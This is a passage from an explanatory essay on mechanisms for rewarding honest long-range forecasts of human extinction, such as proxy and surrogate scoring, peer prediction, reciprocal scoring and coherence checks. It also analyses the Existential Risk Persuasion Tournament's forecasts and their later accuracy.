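Their proxy is the crowd's average forecast, pushed away from 50% by squaring the odds. An average of 70% becomes 84.5%, which is right if two people each saw separate evidence pointing to 70%. If they saw the same evidence, the answer should stay at 70%. To choose the right adjustment, the organiser has to know how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. The researchers chose squaring based on earlier forecasts whose outcomes were known. The adjustment is large for rare risks. An average of 10% becomes 1.2%, so a forecaster who believes 10% and can work out the proxy in advance does best by reporting 1.2%.

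The researchers tested the proxy on 5,728 forecasts by 426 people in the Good Judgment Project, covering 98 questions about world politics. They compared pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. With 30 questions, the proxy identified the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than those scores, probably because scores based on so few outcomes depend heavily on luck.

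That is an impressive result for a score that needs no waiting, but it only tests the proxy as a measurement. Nobody paid the forecasters according to the proxy, so they had no reason to aim for it. Witkowski and colleagues leave testing it as an incentive to future work and note that a crowd-based proxy can have dishonest equilibria, as peer prediction does. The questions also closed within a year, and a crowd that forecasts such questions well may be badly biased about 2100.

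### Correcting for a stand-in that is often wrong

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, accept a stand-in that makes mistakes and correct the payment for them. Suppose a stand-in answer is wrong 30% of the time, whether the truth is "yes" or "no". When it is "yes", the organiser pays 1.75 times the Brier payment for "yes" minus 0.75 times the payment for "no". When it is "no", he does the reverse. A forecaster who says 10% gets the following:

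| Stand-in answer | Ordinary Brier payment | Corrected payment |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | $0.19 | −$0.41 |
| "No" | $0.99 | $1.59 |

If the true answer is "no", the stand-in is right 70% of the time, so she gets 0.7 × $1.59 − 0.3 × $0.41 = $0.99 on average. If it is "yes", she gets $0.19 on average. She would have earned the same amounts if paid on the real outcome, so honesty is still her best choice, but her payments vary more. Her two possible payments are $2 apart instead of $0.80, and they would be $8 apart if the stand-in were wrong 45% of the time.

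The organiser can take the stand-in from a random colleague's forecast. If the colleague says 30%, he draws "yes" with a 30% chance. He then has to work out how often such answers are wrong without knowing any true answers, which he does by counting how often colleagues' answers agree over many questions. Suppose the truth is "yes" for 20% of the questions, and stand-in answers are wrong 30% of the time, whichever answer is true. Then one random colleague's answer is "yes" 38% of the time, two are both "yes" 17% of the time, and three are all "yes" 9% of the time. These three figures are enough to solve for the share of true "yes" answers and the two error rates, one for when the truth is "yes" and one for when it is "no".

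The same counts would also arise if 80% of the true answers were "yes" and colleagues were wrong 70% of the time, so the organiser must know whether "yes" or "no" is more often true. This is easy when the questions are about rare disasters. With enough questions and forecasters, honesty is then the best choice whatever strategy the others use, provided their reports still carry some information.

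Liu and Chen tested their scores on seven sets of human judgments and found that the scores ranked reports in much the same order as scores based on the true answers. On data from a forecasting competition, their scores also came close to participants' real average Brier scores.

The method needs many similar questions, and colleagues' errors must be independent. If everybody copies one source, colleagues always agree, and the three equations give an error rate of zero. The organiser would then treat the source as the truth and pay people for repeating it.

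### What takes the outcome's place

Like peer prediction, all three methods let an organiser pay for forecasts of human extinction without waiting to see the outcome, so the payment weight is 1 and the incentive to report zero disappears. But the forecaster's pay depends on other people's judgment. In the three-person market, if Carol says 1% out of malice or carelessness, Ann loses 0.50 points and Carol still gets her fee.

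*Evidence Markets* (2026) makes the same substitution with a market that settles according to the evidence its traders submit. The more the evidence favours an answer, the more likely the market is to settle on it. A trader's profit therefore depends on how well she predicts the settlement, which may differ from the event's outcome. Existing markets mostly settle by other methods. The survey *SoK* (2025) lists appointed arbiters, networks of reporters and votes among the ways decentralised prediction markets settle, and describes schemes with formal guarantees of truthfulness as a growing line of theory. It also cites evidence that traders manipulated prices just before short-term Bitcoin markets settled. Traders would have a similar incentive to manipulate a self-resolving market if they could predict when it would end.

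In *Save 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose periodically scoring forecasters on questions about 2050 against interim indicators and the consensus of later forecasters. They compare this to futures markets, where traders settle gains and losses daily. But they warn that a futures price must meet the real price when the contract expires, while a forecast about 2050 has no such constraint for decades, so noise and sentiment may dominate.

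The real outcome can anchor these payments if someone will be there to observe it. For a question about population in 2050, the organiser can pay the 2049 forecasters for how closely they predict the actual count, the 2048 forecasters for how closely they predict the 2049 forecasts, and so on, so that each forecaster waits only a year. This doesn't work for a question about human extinction by 2100. The 2099 forecasters could collect only if humanity survived, so they would do best by reporting a zero probability of extinction. The 2098 forecasters would then do best by predicting that zero, and so would everyone before them. The organiser has to end the chain before the outcome and trust the last forecasters to report honestly.

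## How far payment without an answer reaches on extinction

An organiser who pays forecasters based on what other forecasters report can pay them now, so they no longer gain by calling extinction impossible. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 such methods, lists catastrophic risk among the problems they address. But it advises against using them in science, policy or business yet, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. The methods' proofs depend on assumptions about the questions and the people answering them, and "Will humanity be extinct by 2100?" fits most of these assumptions poorly.

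### One question instead of many

Some of the best guarantees need several similar questions. Kong's payment, for example, would need 20 questions in a survey that offered ten probability ranges. Humanity can go extinct only once, and questions about different threats aren't similar enough to count toward the 20.

Splitting the question by date doesn't help. Suppose the organiser asks whether the risk of extinction is high or low by 2070, 2080, 2090 and 2100, and each forecaster gives the same answer for all four dates. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment takes how often forecasters agree on the same question and subtracts how often their answers to different questions agree. Here the two rates are equal, so honest forecasters expect to earn nothing.

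That leaves methods designed for a single question, such as the Bayesian truth serum, whose proof requires the forecasters to share a common prior.

### Experts who disagree about how the world works

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and skilled generalists discussed the risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. This is hard to reconcile with the two sides having a common prior. Srinivasan and colleagues summarise theoretical work, beginning with Robert Aumann in 1976, showing that rational people with a common prior must eventually agree if they keep exchanging information. The two sides may have reasoned badly or stopped too soon, but they may also have started from different models of the world.

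Suppose 80% of a large group of forecasters put the chance of extinction at 1%, the rest put it at 20%, and everyone knows this. The organiser pays each forecaster a Brier payment, using a random colleague's forecast in place of the outcome. If the others are honest, that forecast averages 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%, or 4.8%, so each forecaster's best report is 4.8%, whichever figure they believe. If they all work this out, they will all report 4.8% to the organiser, even though none of them believes it.

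He could score each camp only against its own members. This removes members' incentive to move their answers towards the other camp's, but he then has two answers, and the payments don't help him choose between them.

*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) proves that paying people for matching answers can reward honesty without a common prior if their beliefs are "self-dominating", meaning that whatever answer a person holds, she thinks it is also a colleague's most likely answer. Pessimists who know they are a minority don't meet this condition. The truth serum's data would let an organiser check whether respondents share a prior, but according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, no study has reported doing so, and public data from similar surveys show that priors often differ widely.

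Even when forecasters share a common prior, the organiser may not know it. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that he then can't stop them from jointly relabelling their answers, for instance by saying "low" whenever they mean "high" and the reverse. Forecasters are unlikely to do this on purpose, but a whole field might get used to calling a 10% risk "1%" and a 1% risk "0.1%" to avoid sounding alarmist. The truth serum would pay the field's members exactly as much as if they had used the right labels.

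### A small field

The truth serum's original formula needs many respondents, and few people study extinction. Those who do also tend to know each other's views. This affects reciprocal scoring, which pays members of one team for predicting the median forecast of another team of skilled forecasters.

Karger and colleagues, who recommend the method for existential risks, consider a forecaster who has read a brilliant article in an obscure language. If she thinks nobody on the other team has seen it, she does best by ignoring it. They propose using big teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. With five people, it is 59%. Even in a big team, whoever finds the article must persuade enough colleagues to move the median.

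Forecasters may also rely on stereotypes about the other team. Karger and colleagues imagine a team that dismisses its opponents as obsessed with biological war and simply mirrors that view in its forecasts. They suggest recruiting people with strong track records, keeping team membership anonymous and monitoring the discussions. Anonymity is less useful in a field where most people have published their opinions.

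An organiser could avoid the mathematics and tell forecasters that honesty pays best. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* calls this the "intimidation method" and concludes that it reliably makes answers more accurate. It also warns that the claim can be false when the assumptions fail, and that people who discover this may stop trusting the organiser. This is a risk with experts on extinction, who could probably discover that the claim was false.

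### When a cheap cue pays better than research

Karger and colleagues also imagine an organiser who asks Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and pays them only if all three give the same number. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each number is an equilibrium if all three choose it.

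Karger and colleagues remove the first two equilibria by assuming that everyone is sure at least one forecaster will do the modelling, and that everyone who does it will get the same answer. Without that certainty, the quick search can pay better. Suppose only Anna and Bob take part and the prize is $100. If Bob thinks there is a 30% chance that Anna will do the modelling and a 70% chance that she will do the search, he expects $30 for modelling and $70 for searching, even before counting the extra work of modelling.

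Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that more sophisticated payments have the same weakness. Their motivating example is students who grade each other's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or just glance at its length and formatting, which takes no effort but may reveal nothing about the essay's quality.

Suppose the students' impressions from a glance match each other in the same statistical pattern as their careful judgments do. An organiser who sees only the reports, and doesn't know in advance which pattern to expect, must pay the same for both. Careful reading takes more effort, so every student is better off if they all just glance.

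Forecasters asked about extinction might all use a figure from a well-known book, such as 10%. Suppose $100 of research would lead half of them to 5% and half to 25%, and the organiser pays each forecaster up to $1,000 according to a Brier score against a random colleague's forecast. If everyone does the research and reports what they found, they earn $980 on average, or $880 after research costs. If everyone repeats the book's 10%, they each earn $1,000 without doing any research.

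The proof shows only that each method it covers fails in at least one situation. It doesn't cover the original peer prediction method or Prelec's original truth serum, but neither helps much with extinction, because nobody knows how the experts' evidence is distributed and there are few experts.

When no low-effort cue is available, paying people based on their colleagues' answers can encourage work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes an experiment in which people guessed which of two boxes was the "true" one and could do extra tasks to draw marbles from the true box. People whose pay depended on others' answers did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer than people who bet on the true box. In another study the review cites, scoring people against a proxy made their judgments of low-probability events more accurate than offering no incentive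 did, and worked about as well as the Brier score.

### Occasional checks against the truth

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose comparing some of the reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. The organiser can pay a flat fee for the unchecked reports or use peer prediction to set the payment.

Suppose careful work costs a forecaster $100 and earns her $500 more than using the cue if the organiser checks her report. If he pays a flat fee for unchecked reports, she does the work when he checks at least 20% of all reports. Now suppose he pays for unchecked reports by peer prediction, and everyone else uses the cue. Doing the work then loses her, say, $50 in agreement payments whenever he doesn't check, so he has to check just over 27% of reports to get her to do it.

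Gao and colleagues prove that the flat fee never needs more checks than peer prediction does to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. The proof assumes some conditions on the cue and the scoring, and covers all the peer-prediction methods they knew of that work for small groups without knowledge of the signals' distribution. They used the flat-fee approach in a large class for three years and found it worked well. However, they counted only the cost of checks because grades and points cost the organiser nothing, whereas flat fees for experts cost money.

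For extinction, the difficulty is finding something to check. Even a 1% chance of scoring a forecast against the outcome is enough to make honest reporting the best strategy, but that chance must be the same whatever the outcome. An organiser who plans to check in 2100 can do so only if humanity survives, so forecasters again do best by reporting a zero probability of extinction.

A panel of trusted forecasters could replace the teaching assistant, but the panel would have only the evidence that everyone else has, whereas an assistant can read the essay. If the panel's estimate is ten times too low, checking forecasts against it rewards forecasters for making the same error.

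Nearer events are a better candidate. Karger and colleagues propose scoring forecasts of early-warning indicators. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find suitable questions by asking experts to build simplified networks of informative questions about AI risk. As with near misses, scoring such forecasts checks how well people predict the nearer events, but not their beliefs about what will follow.

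"Choice-matching", which *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* also reviews, is meant to connect the two. Each forecaster says whether the risk of extinction is above or below 5%, and also forecasts an event that will resolve by 2030. Half of her pay, say, depends on her own score for that event, and the other half on the average score of the forecasters who gave the same answer about extinction.

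Suppose she thinks that the risk of extinction is above 5% and that the nearer event has a 60% chance. She expects people who say "above 5%" to give the event 60%, and people who say "below 5%" to give it 20%. Under the $1,000 Brier payment, she expects the first group to earn $760 each and the second group $600. Claiming "below 5%" would cost her half of the $160 difference, or $80.

If both groups gave the nearer event 60%, she would lose nothing by lying. A second question that avoids this problem is hard to find. In a study in Warsaw, researchers matched people's willingness to pay for solar panels with their donations to reforestation. Only 54% of participants thought that people who would pay more for the panels would also donate more, and 25% thought they would donate less.

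### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose all these difficulties disappear, and a hundred honest, hard-working forecasters study the same evidence and all report a 1% chance of extinction. That figure could be right, or the evidence could be misleading and the true risk 10%. The reports are the same in either case, so any formula that calculates payment from the reports alone will pay the same amount.

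Adding forecasters doesn't solve the problem either. Averaging 100 forecasts reduces independent errors of about five percentage points to about half a point, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the forecasters share. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

They model a forecaster who cares about being right and about winning a prize for being close to the other forecasters' average. Let α be the weight she puts on the truth and π the size of the prize. Her best report is

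(α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects) / (α + π).

The model assumes that everyone's information is right on average, so she expects the others' average to match her own estimate and reports it honestly. Suppose instead that she alone has noticed an error the others share, and that she believes 10% but expects them to average 2%. If α and π are equal, she reports 6%. If π is nine times α, she reports 2.8%. A bigger prize encourages everyone to do more research, but it also makes the one person who has found the error less willing to reveal it.

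### What logic alone can test

An organiser can detect some errors in a single forecaster's reports without knowing the outcome or comparing them with another forecaster's reports. If humanity is extinct by 2050, it is also extinct by 2100, so a forecaster who reports a higher probability of extinction by 2050 than by 2100 has made an error.

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of human extinction at 6% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. A trader who treats these numbers as prices sells her, for 6 cents, a contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2050. He also buys from her, for 4 cents, a contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2100. She starts 2 cents down.

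| What happens | She is owed | She owes | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2050 | $1 | $1 | −$0.02 |
| Extinction between 2050 and 2100 | $0 | $1 | −$1.02 |
| No extinction by 2100 | $0 | $0 | −$0.02 |

After extinction, nobody would be left to settle the contracts in the first two rows, but she has already paid the 2 cents and won't get them back whatever happens.

Her probabilities for the separate causes of extinction must also add up to her probability of extinction overall. Suppose she gives a 3% chance that AI will be the main cause of extinction by 2100, 2% to an engineered pandemic, 1% to nuclear war and 1% to anything else, for a total of 7%. If she also puts the total risk at 5%, the trader can sell her the four contracts for 7 cents and buy from her a contract on extinction from any cause for 5 cents. She again loses 2 cents whatever happens.

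A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a "Dutch book". Probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use de Finetti's theorem that probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats the existence of a Dutch book as a yes-or-no test, because a trader can increase the loss without limit by raising the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stakes to $1, which makes the loss a measure of incoherence. In the example with two dates, the trader would use two 50-cent contracts and gain 1 cent. This matches the smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent, which is to move each by one percentage point, to 5%.

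### Does consistency track accuracy?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this on language models, partly because long-range questions take too long to resolve. They ran ten kinds of checks on questions that resolved between May and August 2024, then compared each model's inconsistency with its average Brier penalty. A correlation of 1 would mean the penalty rose in exact proportion to the inconsistency.

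| What the check requires | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| An event is no more likely than something it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

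A second measure of inconsistency gave higher combined figures, 0.85 and 0.66. The comparison of 2050 with 2100 is the kind of check shown in the second row, where the correlation was modest. Paleka and colleagues note that they tested few models and that better models may simply be better at both tasks.

When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one consistency check, the forecasts improved on that check, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy on real outcomes. They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers can later test whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

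Later results vary. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models scored very well on two types of consistency. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about stock returns, one question per session, and found that incoherence varied about a hundredfold between models. The more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although all the models' Brier penalties ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

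Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 still broke these rules. Moving its forecasts to a consistent set removed every violation but cut its Brier penalty by only 2.8%. Another method also removed every violation but raised the penalty by 4%. For their own method, they trained a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them. This left some violations but cut the penalty by 9.3%, or by only 2.7% when they removed the reasoning. Inconsistent forecasts may therefore be most useful for showing where to re-examine the arguments.

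A coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. On extinction, one forecaster might give a probability of 0.1% by 2050 and 0.2% by 2100, and another 20% and 40%. If the probabilities each gives to separate causes of extinction add up to their totals, both pass a coherence check, though they disagree by a factor of 200.

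Checks that link extinction to events people will observe can be slightly stricter. Suppose a forecaster says a technology has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and that if it does, extinction by 2100 has a 20% chance. To be consistent, she must then put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 10% or more. An ordinary scoring rule gives her a reason to be honest about the 50%, at least if the organiser can pay her in 2040 whether or not the technology has arrived. But nothing gives her a reason to be honest about the 20%, and if she changes it to zero, she can report a total of zero too. A forecaster can give extinction a 0% chance for every date, cause and condition and still be consistent.

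## What the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows about long-range answers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is the largest attempt to pay people for forecasts of human extinction. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts up to two years ahead. The others were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Both groups answered dozens of questions with dates as late as 2100, so the organisers needed a way to reward forecasts that they couldn't check for decades.

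### How the organisers paid for answers

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and the reasons for them. According to the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they would work alone first. They had to commit at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and would earn between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

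According to Astral Codex Ten, participants could earn money for persuading others and for correctly predicting nearer events, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this method on ten questions about topics such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19, all of which resolved within four weeks. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and offered each group five prizes of $100. One group's prizes went to the people closest to the real outcomes, another's to the people closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third's to people drawn at random. In standard deviations from the random-prize group's average, where lower is better, the median error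 was −0.53 in the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 in the group scored against the panel and −0.34 in the random-prize group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group scored on outcomes had a small but statistically significant lead over the group scored against the panel.

This is good evidence that a panel's forecasts can substitute for the outcome when the panel forecasts well. The 17 superforecasters did forecast well, with more accuracy on the main measure than any of the three groups, but nobody knows whether any panel forecasts well for 2100.

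The XPT also used reciprocal scoring differently from the 2021 experiment, in which each person gave a single set of estimates, so someone who disagreed with the panel had to choose between her own view and theirs. XPT participants gave their own forecast and then separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Their reciprocal scores depended on those predictions. Someone who believed that extinction had a 10% chance, and expected the experts to say 6% and the superforecasters 1%, could report all three numbers honestly without penalty.

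But she earned nothing directly for her 10%. She had a reason to research the question if she thought others would too, since the research would help her predict their answers. The organisers mostly had to take her own number on trust.

A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out of the tournament. Another commenter, who took part, spent about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback. By then he had forgotten his reasoning and had to rely on his notes.

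### The answers for 2100

The XPT counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100.

| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
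| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Participants gave these opinions in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023, the institute asked a few of them whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and Astral Codex Ten reports that they mostly didn't.

The medians don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, converted the forecasts into yearly risks. His figures imply that the middle 90% of nonzero forecasts of extinction by 2100 ranged from about 0.001% to about 49%.

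Grilo also counted the forecasts of exactly zero. Five of 157 people put the probability of extinction at zero, and all five were superforecasters. Seven of 163 gave zero for extinction caused by AI, and ten of 161 gave zero for extinction caused by nuclear war.

The ten people who said zero for nuclear war probably weren't trying to get the best score in a surviving world. Someone with that aim would say zero on every extinction question, but at most five of them said zero for extinction overall. The others seem to have thought that nuclear war in particular couldn't kill nearly everyone. Participants often argued that it would be very hard to reduce the population to the threshold of 5,000 survivors. One team, discussing AI, pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Grilo supposes that the people who said zero meant an astronomically low number.

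The XPT didn't pay only survivors. Its organisers could calculate reciprocal scores as soon as the tournament closed, so participants gained no money by saying zero. The rarity of zeros is therefore not evidence against the argument that forecasters do best by reporting zero when only survivors are paid. The organisers also never randomly assigned a group to survivor-only payment, so there are no answers to compare the XPT's with. The gap between experts and superforecasters doesn't show an effect of incentives either, because both groups worked under the same rules.

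A researcher could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning forecasters to be paid either now or in 2100. It would need many people because forecasts vary so much. In Grilo's data, the 95th-percentile forecast of yearly extinction risk is about 68,000 times the 5th-percentile forecast. If the logarithms of the forecasts follow a bell curve, the researcher would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an incentive that halved the typical forecast, but only 34 per group to detect one that cut it to a tenth.

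The effect may well be too small to detect. If survivors were paid up to $1,000 in 2100 based on their Brier scores, someone who had said 0.38% would get only 89 cents more than someone who had said 3%.

Differences between groups of forecasters can easily be larger than that effect. Metaculus points are useful only to survivors, which should push its forecasts of catastrophe down. Yet Hadshar cites a Metaculus forecast of 1.9% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 95% of humanity by 2100, five times the XPT superforecasters' figure for extinction caused by AI. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since a catastrophe could kill 95% of humanity and still leave 400 million people alive. Metaculus may also attract people who already worry about such risks, as Astral Codex Ten suggests.

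### Why the best predictors of other people gave lower risks

Participants who were better at predicting what others would say tended to give lower probabilities of extinction. Hadshar compares the top 20% of each group by reciprocal score with the whole group.

| Median forecast of extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Whole group | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
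| Domain experts | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who predict other forecasters' answers well also predict the future well, this is a reason to favour the lower figures. Hadshar mentions evidence that forecasters with better reciprocal scores are more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody has been able to check whether this holds for questions about 2100. The best fifth of the experts also consisted of only five people.

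Superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply have known each other's opinions.

The pattern could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose one superforecaster believes that AI has a 0.4% chance of causing extinction and predicts that the median answer among her colleagues will be the same. Another believes the chance is 20% and predicts a median of 10%. The actual median was 0.38%, so the first gets the better score, and she would get it even if the true risk were 20%.

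Karger and colleagues report in their 2025 article that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated how high others' forecasts of long-range AI risk would be.

### Whether distant dates encourage extreme answers

Karger and colleagues suggest that four months of argument changed so few minds because participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they were less likely to get embarrassing feedback. As evidence, they report that people who strongly believed in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range.

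This effect differs from that of survivor-only payment, which pushes every forecast of extinction towards zero. But we can't tell whether a believer's short-range or long-range forecast is closer to her real opinion. She may be exaggerating about 2100, or she may be understating the risk over the next two years to protect her reputation.

She may also believe both numbers. A person who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should give a low probability for 2024 and a high one for 2100. Even if the risk is constant, the gap between two forecasters' answers widens with time. If one honest forecaster thinks the yearly risk is 0.1% and another thinks it is 0.01%, their answers differ by 0.7 percentage points over eight years and by 6.7 points over 78 years.

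The published medians for extinction caused by AI show how much depends on the way we measure the disagreement.

| By | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.02 | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1.07 | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 2.62 | 8 |

The groups' median forecasts differ by more percentage points for later dates, but the ratio between them is smaller. These medians cover all the experts, not only the strongest believers in AI risk, so they don't contradict what Karger and colleagues found. But they show that a growing gap in percentage points is weak evidence that people became less careful.

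Distant feedback also does not easily explain the believers' mistakes about other people. Organisers could score those predictions within months and participants could earn money for accuracy, yet the believers still guessed too high. This fits a sincere misjudgment of their colleagues, perhaps after a one-sided search for evidence, better than deliberate exaggeration, which would have cost them money.

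Participants often blamed the format. One described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the persuasion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

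The Forecasting Research Institute's next project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and gave them more time on that one subject. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Ezra Karger says in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *#200* that participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but hardly converged. Shallow discussion may have made the XPT worse, but more discussion didn't produce agreement among people chosen because they disagreed.

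The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would change participants' minds. Even the best question they found would be expected to narrow an initial gap of about 25 percentage points by only about one point. Forecasters with such different views about 2100 can therefore agree about the next few years, and their short-range forecasts may look equally moderate even if everyone reports what they believe.

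Much of the disagreement in this smaller group was about timing. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of AI-caused disasters over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. There is weak evidence of the same pattern in the XPT. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully replace human labour, or transform the economy as much) would exist by 2070.

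| Median chance of extinction | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI by 2100, no assumption | 2% | 0.225% |
| By 2100, if general AI exists by 2070 | 6% | 1% |
| By 2200, if general AI exists by 2070 | 7% | 3% |

The first row differs from the main results because it covers only people who answered the survey. If we assume that general AI arrives, the experts' figure is still six times the superforecasters'. Extending the period by another century reduces the ratio to about two.

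Another possibility is that some people see the world as more fragile in general. Participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for nuclear war and biological threats. A commenter on the tournament's announcement gives the experts' median for nuclear extinction by 2100 as 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI was similar, at eight. If the experts had exaggerated AI risk in particular, we would expect the AI ratio to exceed the nuclear ratio by more.

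Self-selection among the experts could have the same effect. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Members of that movement often work on preventing extinction, and people who already worried about extinction may have been more willing to spend months forecasting it.

Some of the spread may arise because small probabilities are hard to express. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who are more used to probabilities. But an effect a thousandth as large would still change a forecast by a factor of 1,000, far more than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

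Karger and colleagues' explanation is therefore possible, but different beliefs about timing and fragility explain much of the same evidence. The XPT can't separate the two explanations, because a later date changed both the risk of embarrassment and the event being forecast.

### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 38 of the XPT's short-range questions had resolved by mid-2025. (It counts 172 questions in all, presumably because it treats different dates as separate questions.) The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

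Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and experts were more optimistic than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

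Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow trends, or unlikely events that didn't happen, so they gave little evidence of who could foresee something unprecedented.

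The institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their forecasts of long-range risk. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so trusting them would not settle the argument about extinction.

This also makes the earlier result about reciprocal scores look less important. Participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates, but those who were good at predicting events did not. If general forecasting skill led to low extinction forecasts, we would expect them from both groups. Knowledge of other forecasters' opinions explains the difference more easily, although 38 questions may be too few to reveal a weak link between skill and low forecasts.

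The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute has also announced a panel that will follow experts' predictions of AI progress over time, and lists "incentivizing truthful long-run forecasts" among its earlier work. Repeated forecasts would let researchers see whether the same people's forecasts become more moderate as a date approaches. To tell whether fear of embarrassment or new evidence caused the change, researchers would also need to vary at random how soon people expected to be scored.
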